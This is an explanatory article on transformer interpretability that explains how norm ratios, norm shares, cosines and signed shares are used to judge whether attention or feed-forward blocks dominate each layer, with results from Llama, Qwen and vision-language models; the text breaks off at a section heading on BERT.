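# Measuring whether attention or feed-forward blocks dominate each transformer layer, with norm ratios and Kullback-Leibler divergence

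## What attention and feed-forward blocks add to a layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block, which moves information between different places in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each place separately. The feed-forward block is also called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron, or the FFN. Each block adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total. Researchers who study the inside of these models often want to know which of the two additions matters more in a given layer. Some compare the lengths of the two vectors, using ratios of norms. Others compare how much each vector changes the model's prediction of the next word, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory.

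The method has no standard version. It grew out of several lines of work, and the claim that one block "dominates" a layer does not mean the same thing in every paper.

### The running total

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 36 layers, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. This model looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token, and from then on it keeps one vector of that size for every position in the text.

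*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. In the paper's description, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a learned matrix, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result.

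Take one position in the text and write h for its residual vector on entering a layer. In the usual modern design the layer then takes two steps:

- attention computes a = Attn(Norm(h)), and the layer adds a to the stream, which becomes h + a;
- feed-forward computes m = FFN(Norm(h + a)), and the layer adds m, which makes the stream h + a + m.

The letters follow *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). The first line leaves out the vectors at other positions, which attention also takes as input.

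So the layer's output is exactly h + a + m. The next layer starts from that sum and adds two more vectors. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) unrolls this recursion into one sum over all layers. For gpt-oss-120b, the sum would be h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₆ + m₃₆, where h₀ is the original token vector. It has 73 vectors, each with 2,880 entries. The measurement is possible because the change a layer makes to the stream is a + m, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record a and m separately and compare them.

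The feed-forward block computes m from h + a, so m depends on a even though the two add up exactly to the layer's change. Splitting the change into these two vectors therefore doesn't show how much of m is due to the attention block.

### Normalization and length

The length, or norm, of a vector a is written ‖a‖ and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5.

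Norm, in the two equations above, brings a vector to a standard scale before a block uses it. This operation is different from the vector norm used in norm ratios. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the two common forms, LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm divides the entries by their root mean square and applies the learned scale, without subtracting the average or adding a shift. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and gpt-oss models use RMSNorm.

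Without its learned scale, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into roughly (0.85, 1.13). A block therefore receives the direction of the residual vector but almost no information about its length.

Normalization does not rescale the stream itself, because it is applied only on the branch that leads into the block. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, nothing rescales the stream between layers, so a disturbance that enters at one layer carries forward additively to the output. The vectors a and m likewise stay in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels them.

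### What each block draws on

Attention is the only part of a layer that connects positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in models that generate text from left to right. An attention block contains several parallel heads. At position i, each head scores every position up to and including i and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the normalized vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and takes their weighted sum. The block's output, a, is the sum of these results over all heads.

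In the prompt "The capital of France is", the attention blocks at "is" can move information from the position of "France". Elhage and colleagues regard this movement as the basic action of a head. In their account, the attention weights determine which positions a head reads from, and a separate learned matrix determines what information it moves from them. A head can also put most of its weight on the current position and so move little or nothing from other positions.

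The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the normalized h + a by one learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another learned matrix to return to the width of the stream. The intermediate vector is usually wider than the stream, typically four times as wide in the models Elhage and colleagues discuss. Many recent models split the feed-forward block into "experts" and use only a few for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, a small router picks 4 of 128 experts, and the block takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The result is still a single vector m per position, so the equations do not change.

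Attention runs before the feed-forward block in each layer, so when the feed-forward block processes "is", attention has already written to that position in this layer and every earlier one. The feed-forward block uses only the vector at its own position, but that vector may contain a lot of information from "France". Whatever a feed-forward block adds at "France" can also reach "is" through attention in the next layer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with two terms, one for what a feed-forward block adds directly at the last position and another for what it adds at earlier positions and later attention carries to the last position. The second term is zero in the final layer because no attention block follows.

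### From the last vector to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In a three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The distribution at the last position is the model's prediction of the next token.

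The vector has the same width at every layer, so it is mechanically possible to apply the final normalization and unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network and read off a distribution there. This technique is known as the logit lens.

### Models where the sum needs changing

*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-normalization with plain addition the standard in modern language models. Not every model uses it, so anyone applying these measures should first check the model's design.

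*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists the main older variants. BERT and RoBERTa normalize after the addition, so the stream becomes Norm(h + a), which no longer contains h as a separate term at its original scale. GPT-J runs its two blocks in parallel on the same normalized h. The output is still h + a + m, but m no longer depends on the a of the same layer, and the model never computes the halfway point h + a. To measure the prediction before and after each block in such a model, a researcher has to choose an order for the blocks.

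DeepSeek (2026) departed further from the standard design by replacing the single stream in its V4 models with several parallel ones. If X holds the parallel vectors and F is a block, the update is BX + CF(AX), where A combines the streams into one input for the block, C spreads the block's output back across them, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three matrices partly from the current input. A block still produces one output vector, but there is no single h to add it to, and B remixes the outputs of earlier blocks. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to these models.

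Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not use a uniform running total. Kimi (2026) describes it as retrieving representations selectively across depth. The mechanism comes from Chen and colleagues. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the full form, in which each block receives a weighted mixture of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights recomputed each time. A version that uses fewer resources first groups earlier outputs into summaries. Such a model still produces the outputs a and m, but how much each contributes depends on which later block receives it. The rest of the discussion assumes the ordinary case, h + a + m, unless stated otherwise.

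### Three meanings of "dominates"

Suppose someone claims that attention dominates layer 20. The claim could be about any of three quantities.

Saying that attention dominates a layer could mean that its addition to the residual stream, a, is longer than the feed-forward block's addition, m, so that ‖a‖ > ‖m‖. Csordás and colleagues divide the length of each addition by the length of the stream that the block adds to, which gives ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for feed-forward, where h is the stream entering the layer. *GatePrune* (2025) instead uses "dominates" for a layer where the attention addition is longer than the residual vector it joins, which compares a with h rather than with m.

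The claim could also mean that attention changes the prediction more. We can test this by reading a distribution from each of h, h + a, and h + a + m. Attention dominates in this sense if adding a to h moves the distribution further than adding m to h + a.

Saying that attention dominates a layer could also mean that the model's output gets worse without attention than without the feed-forward block. This can be tested by setting attention's addition, a, to zero, running the rest of the network, and recording how much worse the output gets, then restoring a and doing the same with the feed-forward addition, m. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compare zeroing a block's addition with replacing it with the addition from a different prompt. They argue that the two methods test different things, since a block may matter because it carries particular content or because later computation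 degrades when its output is missing. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) labels layers "MLP-dominant" or "attention-dominant" by the effect of replacing activations, so its labels describe the results of interventions, even though they sound like statements about size.

The definitions do not require these quantities to agree. Length is calculated without reference to the vocabulary, so it does not show whether an addition favours one token over another. The change in prediction does show this, but only at the point of measurement, before any later layer has acted. The effect of removing an addition also reflects how later layers would have used it, and includes any adjustment they make when it is gone.

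OpenAI counts 114.71 billion parameters in the feed-forward blocks of gpt-oss-120b and 0.96 billion in its attention blocks, a ratio of about 120 to 1. This ratio does not determine which block adds the longer vector for a given token, or which one the model could more easily do without.

Each position in each prompt has its own a and m, so a statement about "layer 20" nearly always describes an average over some set of tokens. The block that dominates at the last token of a factual question may differ from the one that dominates on average over a page of prose.

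### Why researchers ask

One reason to compare the two blocks is to find which layers carry out a task, and whether they do so by moving information between positions or by transforming it in place. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares the blocks layer by layer to find the components behind a model's preferences about time.

Another reason to measure these additions is to make models smaller. A block that contributes very little is a candidate for deletion, which saves memory and computation. Someone pruning a model needs to know the loss after removal, but testing every block that way takes many runs, whereas a single run gives the lengths of all the additions. *GatePrune* uses the length of the attention addition relative to its input as part of its case for removing attention blocks. This length is a useful proxy only to the extent that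 it correlates with the loss after removal.

The most ambitious use of dominance measures is to infer whether a model's answer about a document came from the document or from its training, since the output alone may not show which. Attention moves information around the prompt, and many researchers hold that feed-forward blocks store facts. If each block does only that job, a layer where attention dominates draws on the prompt, and a layer where feed-forward dominates draws on memory. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* applies the memory half of this idea by scoring how far knowledge in the feed-forward blocks shapes the next token. The inference needs a good measure of dominance, but measuring a and m cannot by itself establish that each block has only one job.

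## Measuring the size of each addition with norm ratios

The norm ratio divides the length of each block's addition by the length of the stream it is added to. The ratio is ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for feed-forward. A value of 0.1 means that the addition is a tenth as long as the stream.

The norm ratio divides by the stream's length because normalization removes that length before the stream enters the next block. An addition therefore affects that block mainly by changing the stream's direction. If the ratio r is below 1, the addition can change the direction by at most arcsin r, which is 30 degrees for a ratio of 0.5 and about 6 degrees for a ratio of 0.1. The actual change can be smaller, and it is zero when the addition points the same way as the stream.

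Attention's norm share, ‖a‖/(‖a‖ + ‖m‖), compares the lengths of the two additions and leaves out the stream. A share of 0.5 means they are equally long. If attention's share is 0.2, the feed-forward share is 0.8 and m is four times as long as a. The share is the same whether the lengths are 1 and 4 or 100 and 400, so it doesn't measure how much the layer as a whole changes the stream.

Norm ratios and norm shares can disagree about which block dominates. Suppose h has length 10 and a has length 6 but points directly against h, so that h + a has length 4. The feed-forward block then adds an m of length 3. Attention's norm ratio is 6/10 = 0.6, the feed-forward ratio is 3/4 = 0.75, and attention's norm share is 6/9, or about 0.67. Attention has the larger share because its vector is twice as long, but the feed-forward block has the larger ratio because the stream it received was shorter. This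 disagreement requires a to be large relative to h, unless a and m are nearly equal in length. If a is a tenth as long as h, for example, the two denominators differ by at most 10%, so the measures can disagree only when the lengths of a and m are that close.

Csordás and colleagues also report a ratio for the whole layer, ‖a + m‖/‖h‖. The lengths of a and m don't determine the length of their sum, because the two vectors may partly cancel.

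### From one run of the model to one number per layer

To collect the vectors, a researcher attaches hooks, which are small functions that copy a block's output while the model processes a text. Each hook must copy the vector that is added to the stream. For attention, this is the output after the model has combined the heads, and for a feed-forward block with experts, it is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. The researcher can check the copies by confirming that h + a + m equals the h that enters the next layer, up to rounding error.

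The next step is to compute the four lengths ‖a‖, ‖m‖, ‖h‖ and ‖h + a‖ at every position in every layer. A text of 500 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, gives 36,000 norm ratios. That is too many to read individually, so researchers average over positions in one of two ways.

A mean of ratios divides the length of the addition by the length of the stream for each token, then averages the results, so every token has the same weight. A ratio of means divides the average length of the additions by the average length of the streams, which gives more weight to tokens with long residual vectors. Csordás and colleagues describe their quantity as the mean relative contribution, which suggests a mean of ratios.

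The choice matters mainly because residual vectors differ in length. In many language models, the residual vector at the first token is far longer than the others, and most of its length can come from a few enormous entries, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues named massive activations in 2024. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream at an opening marker token grows extremely fast in the first layers and then follows a different curve from the stream at ordinary tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so if every text opens with the same marker, the vector there is the same in every text and contains no information about the particular prompt.

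In a made-up text of 100 tokens, the first token has a stream of length 1,000 and an attention addition of length 10. At each of the other 99 tokens, the stream has length 10 and the addition has length 5. The norm ratio is therefore 0.01 at the first token and 0.5 at every other token. The mean of ratios is 0.495, which describes the typical token well. The ratio of means is 505/1,990, or about 0.25, because a single uninformative token roughly halves the result.

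The mean of ratios fails at a different layer, the one where the huge vector first appears. Suppose the stream has length 10 at all 100 tokens, and the feed-forward block adds a vector of length 1,000 at the first token and 5 at the rest. The first ratio is 100 and the others are 0.5, so their mean is about 1.5. A reader would conclude that the block typically adds a vector longer than the stream, although this happens at only one token in 100. The median is 0.5 in both examples. Leaving out the first token also fixes both, but massive activations can occur at other tokens, so checking the spread of the ratios before averaging is safer.

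A single large entry can also dominate a vector's norm. A vector of 2,880 entries, each equal to 1, has norm 54. Changing one entry to 500 raises the norm to 503. The learned scale in the next normalization may shrink that entry before the block uses it, in which case the norm of the stream is a poor guide to the vector the block receives.

### Comparing whole distributions of ratios

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) compared the full distribution of norm ratios, rather than averages, in two kinds of model. The researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic and, for this analysis, looked only at the last layer of three-layer networks with a stream of 128 numbers. One model had learned to find maximums and medians and to do modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. The other had learned only modular addition. The researchers gave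 both models addition problems and recorded the norm ratio of each block.

They then compared the two models' distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It was almost the same for the attention ratios (0.159) and the feed-forward ratios (0.162). The Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the values lie, was 0.070 for attention and 0.283 for feed-forward. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not show this fourfold difference because it depends only on how much the distributions overlap at each value.

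The model that had learned only addition had higher feed-forward ratios than the mixed model, which had slightly higher attention ratios. From this, Both and colleagues suggest that the addition-only model relies more heavily on its feed-forward block. That is plausible, but each comparison is between the same block in two different models, so it does not show which block dominates inside either one. The two models also have different streams, so a ratio could be higher because the block adds a longer vector or because the stream is shorter.

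This divergence compares histograms of norm ratios, which record what fraction of the measured ratios fell near 0.5, near 0.6 and so on. It is easy to confuse with the KL divergence that researchers measure on a model's predictions. That divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities at one position in a text. Two models could have identical histograms of norm ratios and predict completely different tokens.

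### The mid-network drop in Llama

Csordás and colleagues started by measuring norm ratios to test whether deep language models make real use of all their layers. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that maths performance suffers most when researchers skip or rearrange layers.

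The ratios stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The attention ratio fell the most. The drop occurs at the same depth where the additions change direction relative to the stream, so it is less likely to be a measurement artifact.

The ratio can fall while the additions are still growing, as happened in Llama 3.1 70B, where the stream grew faster with depth than the additions did. Attention's ratio fell more than the feed-forward ratio, so the balance between the blocks shifted towards feed-forward in the second half. Csordás and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found a much milder shift, with attention's contribution declining slightly and gradually relative to feed-forward in later layers.

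Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, the smaller and larger versions of the model, show the same sharp drop. Csordás and colleagues cap the plotted ratios for these two at 1.5, which suggests that some additions are much longer than the residual stream they are added to.

In Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the contributions of later layers drop less than in Llama 3.1, especially in the 14B version. The 32B version has no underused second half, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. So the drop in Llama 3.1 is not a general property of transformers. It was also measured on only ten maths problems, which is a small sample for any claim about how the model processes other kinds of text.

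### Why the stream gets longer

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, excluding the first token. Over 36 layers this compounds to a factor of about 4.9. An addition of fixed norm would therefore have a norm ratio about a fifth as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

The residual stream would grow even in an untrained network. As Csordás and colleagues explain, normalization gives every block input the same scale, so before training all additions have the same expected length. Suppose this length is 1, h₀ also has length 1, and all the vectors are perpendicular, as random vectors with thousands of entries nearly are. Their squared lengths then add up, so after n additions the stream has length √(n + 1) and the next addition has a norm ratio of 1/√(n + 1). In a model with 36 layers and 72 additions, the ratio would fall from 1 at the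 first addition to about 0.12 at the last.

We would expect norm ratios to decline smoothly even if the layers added random vectors, so a smooth decline is not evidence that late layers have learned less. In Llama, the ratios instead stay steady through the first half of the layers, which means the additions there grow in proportion to the stream. After that, the additions no longer grow as fast as the stream.

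Training can lengthen late additions by giving late blocks larger weights. This appears to partly explain why the additions of both blocks in GPT-2 XL grow at roughly the same rate as the stream, although attention's growth slows around layer 30. The matrices that attention uses to transform and write information get larger with depth. The feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 43 also produce steadily longer outputs when given random input of a fixed scale.

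It is less clear why training should favour this growth. One guess is that a block can more easily write a longer vector, which makes an old one relatively small, than erase the old one exactly. Exact erasure would require the old vector's length relative to the block's output, and the block receives the stream without its length. But the streams of some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, get shorter across some layers, so growth is not inevitable.

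The growth rate also puts a lower limit on the size of the additions. If a layer lengthens the stream by 4.5%, the sum of ‖a‖ and ‖m‖ must be at least 4.5% of ‖h‖, and it equals that minimum only if a and m both point in the same direction as h. A layer's total change perpendicular to h would have to be 30% as long as h to produce the same growth.

### What training choices do to late ratios

Weight decay is a standard training method that penalizes large weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that it contributes to low ratios in late layers, where the stream has a larger norm and a block needs larger weights to reach the same ratio. But weight decay also slows the growth of the stream, which should raise the ratios.

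Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, measured the second effect. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with five strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 3.0, and found that stronger decay consistently lowered the variance of the entries in the last layer's residual vector. When the entries average close to zero, the vector's length is about the square root of the product of its width and this variance, so lower variance means a shorter vector.

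They also measured the share of useful layers, meaning those that a simple linear map could not replace. It was 75% with no weight decay and 81% at a strength of 0.1, while perplexity, for which lower is better, fell from 15.63 to 14.83. At a strength of 1.0 the share dropped to 69%, and at 3.0 the model collapsed, with a perplexity of 773. Moderate weight decay therefore shortened the stream and made more layers useful. We still can't infer from this how the norm ratios changed, because the same penalty shrinks the weights that produce a and m. Many training setups also exempt the learned scale inside normalization from weight decay, so the model can lengthen its additions without being penalized.

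LayerNorm Scaling, a 2025 method, divides each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number, so layer 25 receives input a fifth as large as it otherwise would. Muhtar and colleagues list it among the direct ways to control variance. It keeps the residual stream from growing too fast by making late layers' additions smaller at the start of training. Whether late norm ratios go up or down depends on how the weights then adapt.

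Muhtar and colleagues also found large differences between architectures. They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use the whole feed-forward block for every token, and matched them by the number of parameters active per token. The final variance was about six times lower in the smaller mixture-of-experts model than in its dense counterpart, and three times lower in the larger one, so their streams were about 2.4 and 1.7 times shorter. An addition of the same length would have a correspondingly higher norm ratio in the mixture-of-experts model, so comparing raw ratios between the two types could easily mislead.

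### Norm shares in vision-language models

The norm share avoids the problem of the growing stream because it leaves the stream out. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of attention and feed-forward blocks in three vision-language models, in which an image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors and a language model processes them alongside the text tokens. PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with 18 layers, receives 1,024 image tokens per picture.

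Shanbhag and colleagues report each block's contribution as a percentage of the total change, which corresponds to a norm share. They used 100 to 200 captioned images and separated image tokens from text tokens.

| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | Attention 40–60% in most layers; feed-forward over 80% in the last | Attention 40–60% in most layers; feed-forward jumps at layer 7 and in the last layer |
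| Qwen2-VL-2B | Attention ahead in most early and middle layers; feed-forward rises steeply in late layers | Attention 60–70% until the late layers |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Feed-forward ahead in early layers; attention ahead afterwards | Attention over 90% through most of the network |

In most layers of PaliGemma-3B, neither block clearly dominates, because the attention and feed-forward additions are about equally long. In the last layer, however, the length of the feed-forward addition at image tokens jumps from around 100 to around 400. The feed-forward share there is above 80%, so the attention addition must be shorter than 100.

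The late rise in Llama's norm ratios and the late feed-forward surge in PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B suggest that final layers often behave differently from the rest. Shanbhag and colleagues interpret the large final change at text tokens in PaliGemma-3B as preparation for the unembedding. The measured lengths are compatible with this interpretation but are not enough to test it.

At layer 7, the length of the feed-forward addition at text tokens rises to about 100 and then settles down, while image tokens show no such change. Every text token might be undergoing a large change at this layer, or a single massive activation at one of them could be lifting the average, since there are far fewer text tokens than image tokens. Separate plots for each token position would distinguish between these explanations.

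In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) argue theoretically that the relative size of the two blocks' additions affects where tokens end up. They analyse a simplified transformer in which both blocks push tokens continuously around a sphere. Attention's push is a weighted average of vectors multiplied by a matrix V, so it can never be stronger than the largest factor by which V stretches a vector. They prove that a feed-forward block whose push exceeds this threshold can drive nearly every starting arrangement of tokens to a chosen point, whatever the attention matrices are. For some attention matrices, no feed-forward block whose push always stays below the threshold can do this.

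In deployed models, Maranzatto and colleagues found that some feed-forward layers exceed the threshold for some inputs and some later layers stay below it. This is consistent with the large feed-forward share in the last layer of PaliGemma-3B, because the threshold concerns the strongest effect attention could have, whereas a norm share uses the vector attention added on a particular text.

### Architectures that change what the ratio means

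In models that run both blocks in parallel, such as GPT-J, the natural feed-forward ratio is ‖m‖/‖h‖. The attention and feed-forward ratios then have the same denominator, so the block with the larger ratio always has the larger norm share.

BERT and other models that normalize after each addition reset the length of the stream every time, so it cannot grow with depth as it does in GPT-2 XL. The denominator of the norm ratio therefore does not keep growing in later blocks. If BERT had steady norm ratios and Llama had falling ones, this design difference alone could explain the contrast.

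Some newer models normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output. Without RMSNorm's learned scale, all additions from such a block would have the same length, whatever the text. The learned scale allows some variation, but training mostly fixes the length of an addition, so changes in the norm ratio from one token to the next come mainly from changes in the stream's length. A misplaced hook also distorts the measurement more in these models, because a copy taken before the output normalization is a vector that the model never adds to the stream.

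PaliGemma2-10B is built on Gemma 2. Shanbhag and colleagues call its image-token results abnormal compared with those of the two smaller models. The reason may be its larger size or its output normalization, and a comparison of three models cannot separate the two.

Attention Residuals change the meaning of the ratio most. Chen and colleagues designed the method in response to the dilution described above, in which each addition becomes a smaller part of a growing stream. Each later block mixes the earlier outputs with its own weights, so an attention addition of length 10 might have a weight of 0.02 in the input to the next feed-forward block and 0.5 in the input to a much later attention block. It would then contribute a vector of length 0.2 to the first and 5 to the second, so its norm ratio would need a separate value for every later block that receives it.

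*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether the mixture weights, which the model computes anyway, can serve as a measure of importance. The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the more efficient version of the method, which groups earlier outputs into summaries. The model had to look up a value in a short list of keys and values and pick it from four options. Javadov removed one source at a time from the mixtures, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell over 200 examples.

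In the inputs to feed-forward blocks, the sum of the most recent outputs had an average weight of 0.60, and the original token vector had 0.23. Removing the recent outputs lowered the log-probability by 1.25. Removing the original token vector lowered it by 6.38, about five times as much, with nearly all of the effect in the early layers. The summary of the group of layers just completed had an average weight of about 0.09, and removing it made no detectable difference. These results come from an artificial task on which the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Javadov compared only the weights, and a measure that multiplies each weight by the length of its vector might track the effects of removal more closely.

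## Accounting for direction and cancellation

Two long additions can almost cancel. Suppose attention adds a = (3, 0) to the stream and the feed-forward block then adds m = (−3, 1). Their lengths are 3 and about 3.16, so attention's norm share is 0.49 and the blocks seem to contribute about equally. But the layer's total change, a + m, is (0, 1), with length 1. The feed-forward block has removed everything attention added and has added one unit in another direction.

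Comparing lengths misses this because the squared length of a + m is ‖a‖² + ‖m‖² + 2a·m, and the last term also depends on the directions of a and m. The dot product a·m is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. Here the squared length is 9 + 10 − 18 = 1.

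A quick test for cancellation is to divide ‖a + m‖ by ‖a‖ + ‖m‖. The ratio is 1 if the additions point the same way and at least 0.71 if they are perpendicular, so a lower ratio means they partly oppose each other. In the example, the ratio is 0.16.

### The cosine between an addition and the stream

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, regardless of length. Csordás and colleagues computed it between each addition and the stream it joins, comparing a with h and m with h + a. They interpret the result in terms of features, which are directions in the stream that represent some property of the text. A positive cosine suggests that the block strengthens existing features, a negative cosine that it erases them, and a cosine near zero that it writes something new.

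If the stream in the example starts as h = (4, 0), the cosine with h is 1 for attention's output, −0.95 for the feed-forward block's output, and 0 for the whole layer's change. Attention strengthens the stream along h, and the feed-forward block cancels that addition and writes in a new direction. The whole-layer cosine doesn't show this cancellation, so it can't replace separate cosines for the two blocks.

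Csordás and colleagues measured these cosines in Llama 3.1 70B on the same ten maths problems they used for norm ratios. The values were close to zero in the first layer, which they interpret as that layer mainly gathering context from neighbouring tokens. The next stretch of layers had mostly positive values. Through the rest of the first half, the additions tended to point against the stream. Around the middle the sign changed sharply, and later additions mostly reinforced the stream.

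This makes the fall in norm ratios at the same depth somewhat more significant. An addition with a norm ratio of 0.3 turns the stream by about 17 degrees if its cosine with the stream is −0.5, but only about 13 degrees if the cosine is 0.5. Late additions in this model are relatively short and also tend to point in directions that turn the stream less.

Csordás and colleagues say the cosines in all the Llama and Qwen models they tested fit this pattern. If so, the pattern is more general than the drop in norm ratios, which does not occur in Qwen 3 32B.

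They also compared the stream with itself one layer later, but this was much less informative because the cosines were very high throughout, often close to 1. This is partly because a perpendicular change 0.3 times as long as the stream still leaves a cosine of 0.96. Residual vectors also tend to point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy.

Csordás and colleagues note two limits to interpreting the signs. First, models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so the division into strengthening, erasing and writing may not hold. Second, when a block writes new features while strengthening or erasing old ones, the cosine doesn't show the new features. These can make up most of the addition. If the cosine is 0.3, the part of the addition perpendicular to the stream is still 95% as long as the whole addition.

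A cosine of zero is also ambiguous. If h = (5, 5) and a = (1, −1), the two are perpendicular, but adding a to h only strengthens one existing entry and weakens the other, without introducing anything new.

### Cancellation between neighbouring layers

A later layer can also undo what an earlier layer added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the total changes made by every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and a minimum of about −0.4. Layers further apart mostly made perpendicular or reinforcing changes. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the opposition between neighbouring layers.

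A cosine of −0.2 is far from zero for vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, because the cosine between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues count a cosine below −0.1, more than six standard deviations from zero, as a correction. Real layers have preferred directions, so the researchers also built a stricter baseline from pairs of changes drawn independently from what each layer actually produces. A typical correction was about three standard deviations from the mean of this baseline.

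Both baselines assume independence, but the later layer's input includes the earlier layer's output, so neither can be used to show that one layer responds to the other. Patrawala and colleagues therefore varied the strength of one layer's contribution. The next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which is much better evidence of a response than the cosine alone.

The effect on length is modest. Two changes of length 1 with a cosine of −0.2 add up to a change of length 1.26, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular. But this average combines opposite effects, because the next layer cancels the earlier change one for one in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller set of others. An attention addition could therefore dominate layer 10 by any measure taken inside that layer, even if layer 11 then removed the part that mattered.

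The amount of correction also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, newline tokens triggered an average of 12.4 corrections and "sustainability" triggered 7.6. The marker that opens every text triggered none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens whose meaning depends on context get more correction, and the number of corrections did rise by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Cancellation measured on prose may therefore poorly predict cancellation on tables or code.

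Comparing attention blocks only with each other, or feed-forward blocks only with each other, does not account for all of this correction, so both kinds of block contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues separately found that the components around a feed-forward block can cancel some of its effect.

The two blocks can also have opposing effects without their outputs pointing in opposite directions. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) used effective rank to measure how widely a prompt's token vectors spread across different directions. At the layer where this spread was smallest, attention increased it by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward block reduced it by 6.6%. The signs were the same in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. The two effects mostly offset each other, so a measurement taken only before and after the layer would show little change.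 But effective rank describes the whole set of tokens, so opposite effects on it don't imply a negative dot product between a and m at any one token.

### Signed shares

We can divide a layer's net change between its two blocks by measuring how much of each block's addition lies along that change. If attention adds a and the feed-forward block adds m, attention's signed share is a·(a + m)/‖a + m‖² and the feed-forward share is m·(a + m)/‖a + m‖². The shares sum to one because their numerators add up to (a + m)·(a + m), which equals the denominator.

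In the opening example, attention's signed share is 0 and the feed-forward block's is 1. These shares describe the net change fairly, because it lies entirely in a direction that only the feed-forward block wrote to.

Unlike a norm share, a signed share can be negative or greater than one. If m is (−2, 1) instead, the layer's total change is (1, 1), attention's share is 1.5 and the feed-forward share is −0.5. Attention's update goes further in the direction of (1, 1) than the total change does, and the feed-forward update cancels part of it.

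The shares become unstable when the additions almost cancel. With a = (3, 0) and m = (−2.9, 0), the shares are 30 and −29. A few tokens like this can badly distort an average, so reporting the median, or summing the numerators and denominators over all tokens before dividing, is safer.

Removing attention could also change the layer's result even when attention's share is zero. The feed-forward block may have written −3 in the first entry only because attention had just written 3 there.

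### BERT as a sum of four terms

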